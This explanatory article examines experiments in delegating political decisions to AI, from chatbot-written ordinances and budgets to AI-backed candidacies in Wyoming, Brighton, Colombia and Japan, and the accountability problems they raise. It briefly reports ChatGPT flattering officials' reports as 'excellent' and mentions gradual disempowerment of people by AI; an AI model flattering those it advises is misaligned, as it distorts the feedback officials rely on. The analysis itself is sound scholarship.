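# Experiments in handing political and civic decisions to AI systems

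## What it means to delegate a political decision to an AI system

Delegating a political decision to an AI system means letting software decide a public matter, or do the work that largely settles it, on behalf of the people who would otherwise have decided. Since 2018, parties, candidates, governments and researchers have tried this. AI systems have appeared on ballots, held a cabinet title, drafted laws and been used to represent absent citizens. Many of the recent systems are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

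Aides to Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, California, ask ChatGPT for talking points before a ribbon-cutting, and Mahan relies on background memos that it wrote. O'Brien (2025), in *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT also helped draft a $5.6 billion city budget. Mahan still wants a person to verify and question the output.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 on a promise to obey a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen). He had built it on a model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He pledged to serve as VIC's "meat avatar" (Thier, 2024, *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*) and said VIC would cast all of the mayor's votes in the council chamber (Wyoming Public Media, 2024, *Wyoming man seeks to make artificial intelligence the mayor of Cheyenne*).

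Wyoming law did not recognize the pledge. Only a qualified elector can stand for office there, and the official statement in Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* named Miller, a registered voter, as the candidate. Miller can be called a human proxy, meaning a person who legally holds an office or candidacy and promises to carry out an AI system's decisions. If he had won, every vote he cast as mayor would have been legally his own, and he could have broken the promise at any meeting.

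### Who decides and who signs

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while effective authority is the power to determine the outcome, whoever signs. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which calls the second kind "real authority", presents a small model of how the two can be held by different parties.

In the model a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who works for her, must choose among projects that all look alike until somebody studies them. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Each can raise those odds only by putting in effort. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is not, she accepts the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out badly and the agent's favourite will probably do her some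 good as well. Let *B* be her gain from her own favourite project, and α the fraction of that gain she can expect from the agent's favourite. Her expected payoff is then:

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − the cost of her effort

The second term covers the cases in which the agent has effective authority, which occur with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. If a mayor properly studies one matter in ten and an adviser nine in ten, the mayor adopts the adviser's proposal on trust in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), despite having the right to overrule it each time.

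Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both increase the agent's share of effective authority, because they leave the principal less time to inform herself. Miller told Wyoming Public Media that Cheyenne officials were working from documents of more than 400 pages, and he took this overload as a reason to let VIC vote. Their model also gives reason to expect that a mayor who has not promised to defer to an AI will still hand over a good deal of effective authority to whatever summarises those documents.

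### The principal-agent problem

In what social scientists call the principal-agent problem, the person who delegates knows less than the delegate, cannot check everything, and may come to depend on a delegate whose aims are different. The problem arises because delegation divides up a job and also, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), assigns responsibility and authority.

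The usual worry about human delegates is self-interest. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that an AI system without any interests can also depart from what officials wanted, because of skewed training data or a badly defined objective. They identify three risks: officials may be unable to tell how the system reached a result (assessability), officials may lose the staff and skills they would need to take the work back (dependency), and citizens may find no clear way to challenge the result (contestability). Wuttke and colleagues call the combined danger "failure by success" because early gains in efficiency encourage wider use, and the loss of control becomes apparent only later. They present this as a forecast, since few people had yet dealt with AI-run public services.

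Some evidence about whether officials check AI output comes from Washington state, where two newsrooms used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT logs. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes staff catching a made-up figure for airport traffic, a state law that does not exist and a reference to an imaginary document. These catches are encouraging, but chat logs are a poor record of errors that nobody noticed or complained about. A comment from the mayor of Everett, Cassie Franklin, also hints at dependency. She said that her communications team, after several years of staff cuts, had been the first to want AI to help produce enough content.

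Legislatures have long delegated decisions to expert agencies that know more about their fields than the lawmakers who created them or the judges who review them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, examines how American administrative law constrains these agencies. Congress must give an agency a principle to guide its decisions. The agency must notify the public of a planned rule, take comments and give its reasons. A court that cannot judge whether a rule on, say, chemical safety is correct can still judge whether the agency followed these steps. Caputo's subject is the use of AI to govern AI, and he calls the analysis preliminary, but the same tools could apply to a city that drafts its zoning code with a chatbot. The requirement to give reasons is the weakest of these tools for AI, because an LLM will supply a fluent justification for almost anything,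 and the justification need not match the process that produced the answer. Caputo hopes that research into the inner workings of AI systems will reduce this mismatch.

### Five roles for an AI system

An AI system can play at least five roles in a political decision. As a drafter, it writes a text, such as a speech or ordinance, that people then edit and adopt. As an adviser, it analyses a question or recommends an answer. For example, one Everett employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider.

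An AI mediator turns participants' views into a shared statement or a summary. The Habermas Machine, for example, writes statements for groups that disagree. The participants still express their own views, but others may see them only in the system's wording. An AI representative goes further and takes part in place of an absent person, based on information about that person's views. In the last role, an AI system holds a vote or an office, and its output is supposed to count as the decision. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, for example, has given an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board.

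People's formal role shrinks as an AI system moves from drafter to office-holder, but the system's actual influence does not necessarily grow in the same order. In Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people, the city manager Lee Spell wanted rules for data centres. He found a set that another county had considered and told ChatGPT to rewrite it as a Kingsland ordinance, which took under a minute. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, a November 2026 investigation that draws on Spell's chat history, the chatbot wrote and edited most of the document, including its standards for water and noise. The council passed it 3-0 less than three months later. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said they did not know who had put it together.

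A system in the most modest of the five roles supplied most of the wording of a law. ChatGPT can't be credited with the whole decision, because Spell chose the subject and the model text, human drafters in the other county presumably supplied part of the substance, and the council could have changed any line. Still, at least one of the people voting did not know whose choices they were voting on. A grand title, by contrast, can make a system seem more powerful than it is. Albania has called an AI system a minister, but citizens can't tell from the title alone who picks the winning bid for a road.

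### Answering for a decision, and having the right to make it

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can be questioned about it and can face consequences. The treasurer of a tennis club is accountable because the members go through the books once a year, ask about expenses such as a new roof, and can elect somebody else. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, requires all of these elements, so openness alone is not enough. Published chat logs give a council or a court evidence to examine, but accountability begins when that body questions the official and the official has to answer.

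An AI system cannot lose an election or pay a fine, so a person or an organisation has to bear the consequences of its decisions. When someone has signed a decision, it is clear who is responsible, but less clear what the signer can explain. In 2025 Franklin sent a member of Congress a letter urging him to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. Sanford reports that ChatGPT wrote the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt by a member of her administration, and Franklin could not later remember whether anyone had told her. She is plainly answerable for the letter, but she could now defend its arguments only with reasons she worked out afterwards. Caputo notes that American courts do not accept such reasons from an agency and require the ones on which it actually acted.

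Legitimacy has two senses, and an AI system could have one without the other. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for others. A referee appointed by the league has that right even when the whole stadium boos. Sociological legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to Max Weber, is people's belief that the decider has the right. A stranger in a high-visibility jacket who directs cars around an accident has this kind of legitimacy as long as the drivers assume someone sent him. A poll can measure people's belief that a decider has the right to decide, but it cannot establish that the decider has that right.

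Philosophers disagree about where normative legitimacy comes from. Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. By that test alone, a sufficiently reliable machine could qualify. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that legitimacy arises from the democratic justification of the laws. On that view, a machine's good record would not be enough.

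### Whose values go in

Value representation concerns how, and how faithfully, the values of the people affected enter a decision. A decision can be made quickly and cheaply and still neglect some of those values, and the omission can be hard to see. Everett asked ChatGPT to find the main themes in public comments on its long-term development plan. The chatbot put 29 comments in one group and reported serious concern about the pace of growth. A member of staff read the 29 comments and found that their overall tone favoured more housing. If there had been 29,000 comments, the summary might have been all that anyone at city hall read.

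More data does not remove the problem, because many political questions depend on what people want. A reporter asked Miller how VIC would decide whether to accept federal money for a passenger train to Fort Collins, a plan Democrats tended to support and Republicans tended to oppose. Miller conceded that an AI in office might seek "human input" on such a matter, then repeated his hope that pure data analysis could overcome the partisan divide.

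An LLM also brings its own leanings to the answer before any citizen has spoken. A company trains the model on vast amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, so the opinions and omissions in that text affect its output. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines certain requests, and the company decides what counts as a good answer. Whoever sets the assistant up for a particular job then adds standing instructions. Tomašev and colleagues observe that current systems comply with any request that does not clearly break those instructions or the safety training. Miller's instructions told VIC to be funny, to look at things critically and not to be "wishy-washy" when it voted, and the last of these already determines how the system should treat a close question. He believed VIC was unbiased because he had tried to plant biases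 in it and, in his view, failed. At best, his test showed that VIC resisted his own biases, since it could not detect those that came from the training.

The company that makes a model keeps its influence over it after officials start using it. In the Washington logs, ChatGPT praised city reports and policies as "excellent" and "well-crafted". In August 2025 OpenAI released a less flattering version. After users complained, it said it would make that version warmer. Each change altered the feedback that officials got when they used the chatbot to test a policy. In Miller's case, OpenAI took action against VIC under its rules on political campaigning. Miller said that he could still use the bot but the public could not, and that he would move to another company's model if he had to. Under his plan, an unelected company could have changed or switched off the system that cast the Cheyenne mayor's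 votes.

Some researchers worry more about the combined effect of these arrangements than about any one of them. Their concern is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps, without any sudden takeover.

Cases can be classified by what people delegated, which could be a text, a recommendation, a summary, a voice or a vote. They also differ in who could overrule the system, and whether those people had the time and knowledge to do it. A third difference is who answered for the result, and to whom. The fourth is whose values shaped the result, which could be those of the people affected, the official who wrote the prompt, or the company that built the model.

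## AI candidates on the ballot, from Tama in 2018 to Colombia in 2026

Every AI candidate on a ballot so far has run through a human proxy. The proxies made similar promises to follow the software's decisions, but they differed far more over where the software's positions would come from. In two of the five best-known candidacies, members of the public were supposed to make most of the choices.

### Tama's AI mayor and the AI Party

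Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in April 2018 and offered voters an "AI mayor". His posters showed a robot, though Matsuda was the legal candidate. He came last of three candidates with about 4,000 votes, roughly 9% of the total.

The AI Party, which followed in 2019, predated ChatGPT, and its plans had more in common with statistics than with a chatbot. The party said its software would read the minutes of council meetings, pick out the phrases councillors used most and feed the results into policy. It also promised that AI would find unnecessary spending in the budget and redraw transport routes to suit where residents lived and how they travelled. A count of phrases in the minutes shows what councillors talk about, but somebody still has to turn it into a policy. The party nevertheless claimed to entrust all policy-making to AI and predicted that human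 legislators would become unnecessary.

The party's candidates have mostly lost. Hiromi Izawa came second to last in the Tama council election of 2019, and an "AI Mayor" candidacy for governor of Tokyo finished 17th out of 56 in July 2024. The exception is Tsukasa Yuji, who won a seat in the assembly of Kosaka, a town in Akita prefecture, in March 2024. The people of Kosaka can't predict Yuji's votes from the party's claim about AI policy-making, because Yuji holds the seat and can ignore the party's software as easily as its manifesto. Two more parties that give AI a central place, Path to Rebirth and Team Mirai, have since formed in Japan.

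### Denmark's Synthetic Party

Asker Bryld Staunæs, a philosopher and conceptual artist, founded the Synthetic Party in Denmark in May 2022. Its policies came from a model trained on texts that Danish fringe parties had written since 1970, and a chatbot called Leader Lars answered questions as the party's leader. The party wanted to represent Danes who do not vote, a group it estimated at 20% of the electorate.

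The method assumes that fringe-party texts reflect the views of people who don't vote. Some of these people may stay at home because no large party suits them, but others are ill, busy or content with things as they are. The texts are an odd source for their opinions because they come from people who cared enough about politics to start a party. The fringe parties also disagreed with one another, so the resulting programme could contradict itself.

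A new party needed about 20,000 supporting signatures to enter the Danish general election of November 2022. The Synthetic Party fell far short, so it received no votes and never had to work out how a member of parliament would obey Leader Lars. Staunæs has since continued the project as doctoral research and as art. In 2025 the gallery Kunsthal Aarhus hosted his "Synthetic Summit" of AI parties and virtual politicians from countries including Japan, Brazil and Poland. Software and human delegates both contributed to a joint resolution.

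Other AI candidates have had even less to do with governing. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* describes Yas Gaspadar, a chatbot with a computer-generated face. The Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya put it forward for her country's parliament on a platform that included free and fair elections. Her main argument for it, that "he cannot be arrested", was about Belarus and had little to do with AI.

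### AI Steve

AI Steve was an avatar of Steve Endacott, a British businessman who stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion at the July 2024 general election. Endacott headed Neural Voice, the company that made it. Voters could talk to AI Steve online, ask about its positions and suggest policies, and it could reportedly hold up to 10,000 conversations at once. The software transcribed and summarised what people said, and Endacott meant to draw policies from the summaries. Local volunteers, whom the campaign called validators, would score the proposals before he adopted them.

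Despite its name, AI Steve was closer to an AI mediator than to an office-holder, because the plan left the AI little to decide. Voters would propose policies, volunteers would approve them, and Endacott would attend Parliament and vote accordingly, even where he disagreed. He called the technology "a copilot" that would connect politicians with their constituents.

Endacott could hardly have read thousands of transcripts, so a suggestion that the software garbled or left out of its summaries might never have reached the volunteers. Endacott himself had even more influence than the software. He had promised to obey the system, but he also ran the company that could alter it. According to Popular Science, AI Steve started with policies that mirrored those of a party called Smarter UK, so the voters who called were amending a programme that somebody else had chosen. AI Steve received 179 votes,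 about 0.3% of the total, and came last.

### VIC in Cheyenne

Victor Miller's plan for Cheyenne gave residents no such part in making policy. His chatbot VIC would read the city's documents and reach its own conclusions, and Miller, as its "meat avatar", would carry them out. He called this kind of official a "rationally bound delegate", which he defines in Wyoming Public Media's *Candidate behind 'AI for mayor' loses the primary* as a public servant who defers to AI for all decisions and acts as its human interface. VIC would have appointed officials as well as voted. Miller thought the British campaign was "merely using it as a tool", and the contrast is fair, because Brighton voters could have kept making suggestions after the election, while Miller's plan did not require VIC to consider the views of anyone in Cheyenne.

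VIC ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. When Thier asked about VIC's politics, Miller shrugged and said that the literature tended to find such models leaning "a little left". He also called VIC pragmatic and centrist. A voter could have asked the chatbot for its view of, say, a sales tax, but Miller had not given it a programme that anyone could hold it to. Its answer in office might have depended on the documents he supplied and how he phrased the question.

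#### Whose name goes on the ballot

CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reports that Miller filed his papers so that the chatbot's name would appear on the ballot. Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, learned of this through a complaint and wrote to the local clerk that the candidacy violated "both the letter, and spirit" of the state's election code. Gray could not remove the name himself because in Wyoming the municipal clerk certifies candidates for city office.

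On 5 July 2024 Debra Lee, the county clerk, announced that the ballot would carry Miller's name, not VIC's. Vic is a common short form of Victor, and Miller might have passed it off as a nickname if he had publicised VIC less. Lee pointed out that he had repeatedly told interviewers that he and VIC were separate, so printing VIC's name would have confused voters about who was standing. Miller was unimpressed, and told Thier that Gray's investigation showed the drawbacks of having humans in power.

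#### OpenAI's shutdown

In June 2024, while the officials were arguing about the name, OpenAI shut down the tools behind two AI candidacies, including VIC, under its rules on campaigning. It did not need a ruling from an election official or a court to do so.

Miller's fallback was Llama 3, a Meta model that people can download and run themselves. Instead, he rebuilt the chatbot on OpenAI's service as VIC 2.0 and reported that it worked identically. He told Thier that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not found him.

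The supplier shut VIC down two months before the vote, but it could as easily have done so two months after the new mayor took office. Miller would then have stayed in office, and his plan had no rule for what a meat avatar should do without its AI. Removing a human mayor normally takes an election or a legal process in which the mayor can answer the charges, but the supplier could remove VIC on its own, and the people of Cheyenne had no standing to appeal.

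His workaround shows that the company's control was also incomplete, but residents had no good way to check that VIC 2.0 would decide as the first version would have done. Using a downloaded copy of Llama would have prevented OpenAI from intervening, but it would also have left Miller in sole control of the system, able to edit its instructions or switch it off.

Cheyenne held its primary on 20 August. Miller and VIC received 327 of the 11,036 votes for mayor, just under 3%, and came fourth. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, received 6,286.

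### Gaitana IA in Colombia

Colombia reserves two seats in its Senate and one in its House of Representatives for Indigenous communities. On 8 March 2026, voters could vote for a candidacy called Gaitana IA for these seats by marking the letters "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Gaitana is a blue-skinned avatar with a robotic voice, named after an Indigenous woman who became a symbol of resistance in the 16th century. Carlos Redondo, an engineer from the Zenú people of the Caribbean coast, created it with other members of his community.

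Colombian law lets only humans register as candidates, so the electoral authorities approved two people. Redondo stood for the Senate and Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Embera-Katío people, stood for the House. Colombia thus allowed a ballot that advertised the AI even though the legal candidates were human, which is close to what Wyoming had refused.

#### How the majority rule would have worked

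Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* explains the procedure using a 200-page bill as an example. Gaitana would turn the bill into five infographics and send them to its community of more than 10,000 members, who would reply with their views. The software would sort the replies into "yes" and "no" and count them, and the two legislators would vote with the side that had more than 50%.

Under this rule, the members decide on the bill. The AI prepares the documents and counts the votes but has no opinion of its own. Co-founder Natalia Aase made much the same point to the press. In *Gaitana IA* (Acosta, 2026), she objects to headlines about an AI going to Congress and says that humans lead the project. She describes Gaitana as a "consensus tool" that young people from the Zenú community developed and that copies the community's habit of gathering around tables to discuss matters such as fishing or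 women's health.

An AI that acts only as a clerk can still affect the result. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 members reply to a bill, the software counts 310 as "yes" and 290 as "no", and the legislators vote yes. If eleven of those 310 had written something like "only if the river is protected", and meant no to the bill as it stood, the true count was 299 to 301 and the legislators voted the wrong way. The infographics matter even more. Most members would presumably know the bill only through them, and five pictures cannot hold everything in 200 pages, so whoever controls the summary has some of the power over the result, even under a strict majority rule.

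It is also unclear how much of this work an LLM would have done. Aase told Acosta that Gaitana "is not a generative AI" and merely organises what users supply. That is a reasonable description of a voting platform, but it is hard to reconcile with software that condenses a long bill into infographics and reads free-form replies, since people now commonly use generative AI for both.

The accounts of the voting rule also differ slightly. Aase said that at least 100 people had to approve a decision, which is 1% of a community of 10,000. A decision could therefore meet that minimum and win a majority of those who reply while nearly all the members stayed silent. She also said that once the members had reached a consensus, the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". That wording gives Redondo and Rincón more freedom than a promise to follow Gaitana's directives.

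#### Who speaks for an Indigenous community

Lozada and Chandran, in *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia*, report concerns about bias and access. Anyone who can walk to a village meeting can speak there, but the platform requires a device and a connection. People without them would have lost their say over how their legislators voted, and they are likely to be older and poorer than those who kept it. Redondo acknowledged that the system, which ran on three small servers, needed better data security and better ways of combining diverse opinions.

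It is also unclear whom the 10,000 members represented. The reserved seats serve all of Colombia's Indigenous peoples, and one community's way of reaching agreement may not suit the others. Members also included Afro-Colombians, who have two House seats of their own, and according to Aase, Colombian citizens could subscribe through a link. A bill about Indigenous land could therefore have been decided by people from outside any Indigenous community. Aase presented anonymity as a safeguard against corruption, because nobody can pressure a hundred people without knowing who they are. But anonymity would also make it difficult for Indigenous members to find out who had outvoted them.

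Like Gaitana, the elections for these seats are open to outsiders. According to the official voting guide, Registraduría's *Tarjetas electorales para las elecciones del 8 de marzo de 2026*, each voter can choose between the national and the Indigenous ballot for the Senate. But voters elect senators once every four years, whereas Gaitana's members would have voted on every bill.

Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, which Acosta puts at under 2% of the vote for the Indigenous seat. The official count was 276,581 valid votes for the Indigenous Senate seats, and 3,000 would be about 1.1% of that. The two winning lists received 88,116 and 73,203 votes. Another 34,194 people cast blank votes on the Indigenous Senate ballot, more than ten times as many as voted for Gaitana.

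### What the low votes can show

Gray concluded from the Cheyenne result that the AI message "did not resonate with voters". Before the election, David Karpf, a professor of media and public affairs at George Washington University, had called such candidacies a gimmick and told CNN that "no one is going to vote for an AI chatbot to run a city". Miller was heartened by his 327 votes, since he had only a handful of friends and family and most of the voters must have been strangers.

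The figures cannot settle this disagreement, because candidates without a party, money or a record in office usually lose, whether or not they promise to follow an AI's decisions. Miller worked at the local library and ran his campaign alone against a sitting mayor. To isolate the effect of the promise, a researcher would have to show similar voters the same candidate with and without it, but voters in an election see only one version. It is also unclear why people voted for VIC. Some may have wanted government by AI, and others may have enjoyed the joke or disliked the other candidates.

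Voting rules and the size of the field also affected the totals. Matsuda won 9% in Tama in a field of three, where anyone who disliked the other two had no other candidate to vote for. The AI Mayor came 17th in Tokyo, ahead of 39 other candidates, so the AI label does not seem to have put voters off more than the other candidates did. In Colombia, a voter who wanted Gaitana in the Senate had to give up a vote in the national contest. Only about 1.4% of valid Senate votes were cast on the Indigenous ballot, so the great majority of Colombian voters filled in a Senate ballot that did not have the letters "IA" on it.

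The results suggest that none of these places had many voters who already wanted an AI in office enough to support an unknown candidate. They offer little evidence about how people would treat a popular incumbent who made the same promise, or one who relied on a chatbot without saying so.

### Whether anyone could enforce a proxy's promise

The law would not have held Miller to his promise to voters, so he told a local newspaper, "You need to trust me." Popular Science points out that this trust is strained when the AI recommends something against its creator's interests. If VIC had proposed closing the library where Miller worked, he could have voted to keep it open, and his vote would have counted.

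Some constitutions deliberately protect a representative's freedom to ignore instructions. Denmark's binds members of parliament only to their own consciences, not to directions from their voters, so a Synthetic Party member could lawfully have ignored Leader Lars. Colombian voters can recall a mayor or governor who abandons the programme registered with the candidacy, but this rule doesn't cover Congress, where Redondo and Rincón would have sat. For most elected proxies, the only penalties for disobeying the AI would be bad publicity and defeat at the next election.

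A court trying to enforce Miller's promise would also struggle to establish what he had promised. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and a small change of wording can reverse its advice. If Miller had asked VIC about a zoning dispute five times and followed the one answer he liked, he could truthfully have said that he followed VIC's advice. A usable promise would have to specify the model version, the instructions, the documents it reads and the number of times the proxy may ask. The proxy would then have to publish the exchanges so that others could compare them with the votes.

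Gaitana's promise would have been easier to check than VIC's. If the platform had published its counts, anyone could have compared the majority's answer with Redondo's vote in the Senate. Checking whether the software had sorted the replies correctly would have taken more work, but people could have done it by reading a sample. With VIC, there was nothing independent to compare a vote against, because the right answer was whatever the model produced when Miller asked.

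There is a good case for leaving such promises unenforceable. A proxy who had to obey the system could not refuse an unlawful instruction or correct a decision based on an invented statute. Enforcement would also give more power to whoever controls the system. If a court had ordered Miller, as mayor of Cheyenne, to vote as VIC directed, a change to OpenAI's model could have changed his vote. Miller would have been the only person residents could question about it, and he would have had no right to vote differently.

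## Two Japanese parties: one led by an AI, one that uses AI to listen

Two parties that entered Japanese politics in 2025 gave AI different roles. Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would be its leader. Team Mirai built AI tools that interview voters and collect their suggestions, but left the decisions to people. Unlike Japan's earlier AI candidates, neither party asked voters to elect an AI or a stand-in for one. By the end of February 2026, Team Mirai had won twelve seats in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and Path to Rebirth had won none.

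### Path to Rebirth's AI penguin

Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor of a small city in western Japan, came second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo with more than 1.6 million votes. He launched a party, Path to Rebirth, in January 2025. TRT World reported that the party had no policy platform. However, the party's notice to voters in the July 2025 upper house election put education first and called for better conditions for teachers. The party lost all 42 of its races for the Tokyo assembly in June and all 10 of its upper house races in July, and Ishimaru quit in August.

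Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student researching AI, won the party contest to succeed him. On 16 September 2025 he told reporters that the new leader would be an AI with a penguin as its avatar, and that he would be its assistant. Okumura explained that Japanese law requires a party's representative to be a natural person, "so formally, a human serves as the representative" (Lau and Asada, in *AI have a dream?*). He is therefore a human proxy like Victor Miller in Cheyenne, though his office is in a party rather than in government.

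Okumura said the party would "entrust decision-making to AI", but he described a narrower role. Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that the AI would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources among its members, but would not dictate their political activities. Okumura told Lau and Asada that he expected it to eventually make all decisions about party operations. The AI might therefore have chosen which candidate got money for leaflets, and so affected that candidate's chance of winning, but an assembly member from the party could have voted on a school budget without consulting it.

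At the time of the announcement, the party had no start date, no method and no picture of the penguin. Tokyo Weekender reported that Okumura promised a roadmap and said a preparatory committee was in the works. As of December 2026, web searches in Japanese and English turn up no report that the party has built the penguin, given it any power or acted on a decision it made, though an unpublicized prototype may exist. The party also seems to have had little to distribute, since it is not among the parties that received proportional votes (votes for a party list) in the official count of the February 2026 general election by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

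Hiroshi Shiratori, a political scientist at Hosei University, objected that parties run by AI could all end up alike, and called the idea "anti-democratic by nature". That would be a serious problem if several parties let similar models write their policies, but Okumura had not let the penguin set policy. An objection from Thomas Ferretti, an ethicist at the University of Greenwich, applies even to the penguin's narrower job. He told Lau and Asada that people disagree about society's goals. Party members can likewise disagree about where the party's money should go. Some would spend it on the candidate most likely to win and others on a region the party has neglected, so someone would have to tell the AI which to prefer.

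Okumura argued that the penguin, as an AI, could consider voices that people often overlook, but he did not explain how it would collect those views.

### How Team Mirai collects opinions

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer, also ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He came fifth out of 56 candidates with just over 150,000 votes, less than a tenth of Ishimaru's total. During the campaign, an AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions on a 17-day livestream. He founded Team Mirai, the "Future Party", in May 2025.

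Anno's approach is known as "broad listening". It is meant to reverse broadcasting, so that one politician can take in detailed views from thousands of people. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that he wants to involve many people, get a considered answer from each, and extract something usable from all the answers. He credits Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who built public consultation platforms there.

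The party's AI interviewer deals mainly with the first two problems. Staff choose a topic, often a bill before the Diet, set up the interviewer to ask about it and post a link on social media. Anyone can follow the link and talk with the AI. In one session on 18 October 2025, about a bill to reduce the number of seats in the Diet, the interviewer asked whether the participant agreed with the cut. The participant did, which is all an ordinary poll would have recorded. The interviewer then asked for the reasons, and whether the answer would change if the cut fell only on seats filled by proportional representation. The participant was not much interested in that detail, and insisted that the Diet should show the public it could reform itself.

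Software then summarizes the conversations. For the Diet bill, AI reduced more than 36,000 messages to thirteen main findings, with dozens of citations to individual comments. Team Mirai publishes each session anonymously, so readers can check the findings against what people wrote.

A separate tool, Idobata, turns comments into proposed changes to the party's manifesto. In 2024 Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers suggest edits to shared files, and invited the public to edit it. GitHub suited programmers better than most voters. With Idobata, people tell a chatbot what they would like to change, and it writes and files the amendment for them. The policy team compares overlapping suggestions, and Anno decides which to accept.

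The interviewer and its summaries serve as an AI mediator, while Idobata is closer to a drafter. Neither tool has a vote, and Schneier and Sanders describe the finished manifesto as "unmistakably and fully accountably Anno's".

### How many people took part, and how many suggestions survived

By 7 December 2025, the interviewer had held more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics, totalling about 5,000 hours. By March 2026 the total was about 8,000 hours, according to Sanders and Schneier (2026) in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*.

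People probably said less than the hours suggest. The consultation on the Diet bill took up nearly a third of the first 5,000 hours and produced 36,000 messages, including the interviewer's. That is about 22 messages an hour, or one reply from a participant every five or six minutes. In the session of 18 October, the participant replied about two dozen times in forty minutes, roughly three times as fast. Some of the others presumably left the window open while they did something else.

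Version 1.0 of Team Mirai's manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, and the party accepted 348, or 3.6%. The Idobata chatbot filed about 9,500 of the suggestions (98%), and the party accepted 190 of these. The party accepted 158 of the remaining 200 or so, which came from people who did not use the chatbot.

| How the suggestion arrived | Suggestions (approx.) | Accepted | Acceptance rate (approx.) |
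|---|---|---|---|
| Through the Idobata chatbot | 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| Without the chatbot | 200 | 158 | 80% |

The second rate is rough, because a small rounding error in the 98% would change it a lot. But it matches the 2024 figure, from before the chatbot existed. Nishio's *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025) counts 104 proposals on GitHub during the campaign for governor, of which Anno's team accepted 85. Some of the people who edit a manifesto on GitHub may well be staff and volunteers correcting mistakes, and Schneier and Sanders note that some of the changes accepted in 2024 were technical. Even so, the chatbot made it far easier to submit a suggestion than to get one adopted.

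The 2% figure also slightly understates the chatbot's contribution. In July 2025, when the party had received 8,559 suggestions and directly adopted 192, Nishio recorded another 95 that the policy team had consulted while writing related changes. The party's Action Board, an app that gives supporters points for political tasks, may have increased the total number of suggestions. Supporters can earn points by making a policy suggestion, as well as by putting up posters or reposting the party's content.

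#### A vaccine and a tax

When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for a meaningful change that he had adopted, he chose one from July 2024. A GitHub user named sumersummer800 had proposed public funding for vaccinating pregnant women against RSV, a virus that can be dangerous to babies, and Anno's team accepted the proposal after a day. It later became national policy, though Schneier and Sanders do not claim that Anno influenced that, and he had lost the election. The change depended on a public document and a team that answered quickly. It is weak evidence for the usefulness of AI, because it dates from the period when people filed their own suggestions on GitHub.

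In the general election of February 2026, the main parties promised to cut the consumption tax, Japan's national sales tax. Team Mirai's policy app had collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions from voters, including dozens about this tax. After reviewing them, the party decided to keep the tax as it was and instead offered tax relief for families with children and lower social insurance contributions. Sanders and Schneier do not say how many of those suggestions asked for a cut. The party treated the suggestions as advice, whereas under Gaitana's rule in Colombia the majority would have bound the legislators.

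### Election results

Team Mirai won 1,517,890 proportional votes, or 2.56%, in the upper house election of July 2025, earning one seat, which Anno took. In the lower house election of 8 February 2026, it aimed for five seats and won eleven. By the ministry's count, it received 3,813,750 proportional votes, or 6.66%. It also received 156,853 votes, or 0.28%, in single-member districts, where it won no seats.

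Press figures differ slightly. Asia Times (2026) gives the party 3.97 million votes and 6.9%, the figures one gets by adding its district and list votes. Each voter in a lower house election can cast one of each, so this sum counts some people twice.

It is hard to tell how much of this support came from broad listening. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) reports that analysts saw the party's stance on the consumption tax as a critical reason for its success. Tobias Harris, who runs an advisory firm on Japan, thought voters may have liked its "neither left nor right" approach to solving problems. A voter worried about the national debt, for instance, had few other parties to choose from and could have supported Team Mirai without ever using its apps.

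Most of Team Mirai's voters had probably never spoken to the interviewer. Even if each of the 8,200 interviews was with a different person and all those people voted for the party, they would account for about 0.2% of its list votes. The tools could have helped in other ways, for example by producing a better manifesto or making the party look modern.

### Team Mirai in parliament

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which leads the government, won 315 of the 465 lower house seats in February, so Team Mirai's eleven members there can't change the outcome of a vote. Anno is Team Mirai's only upper house member, but the LDP and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, lack a majority in that house. His vote can therefore matter more to them than the eleven in the lower house.

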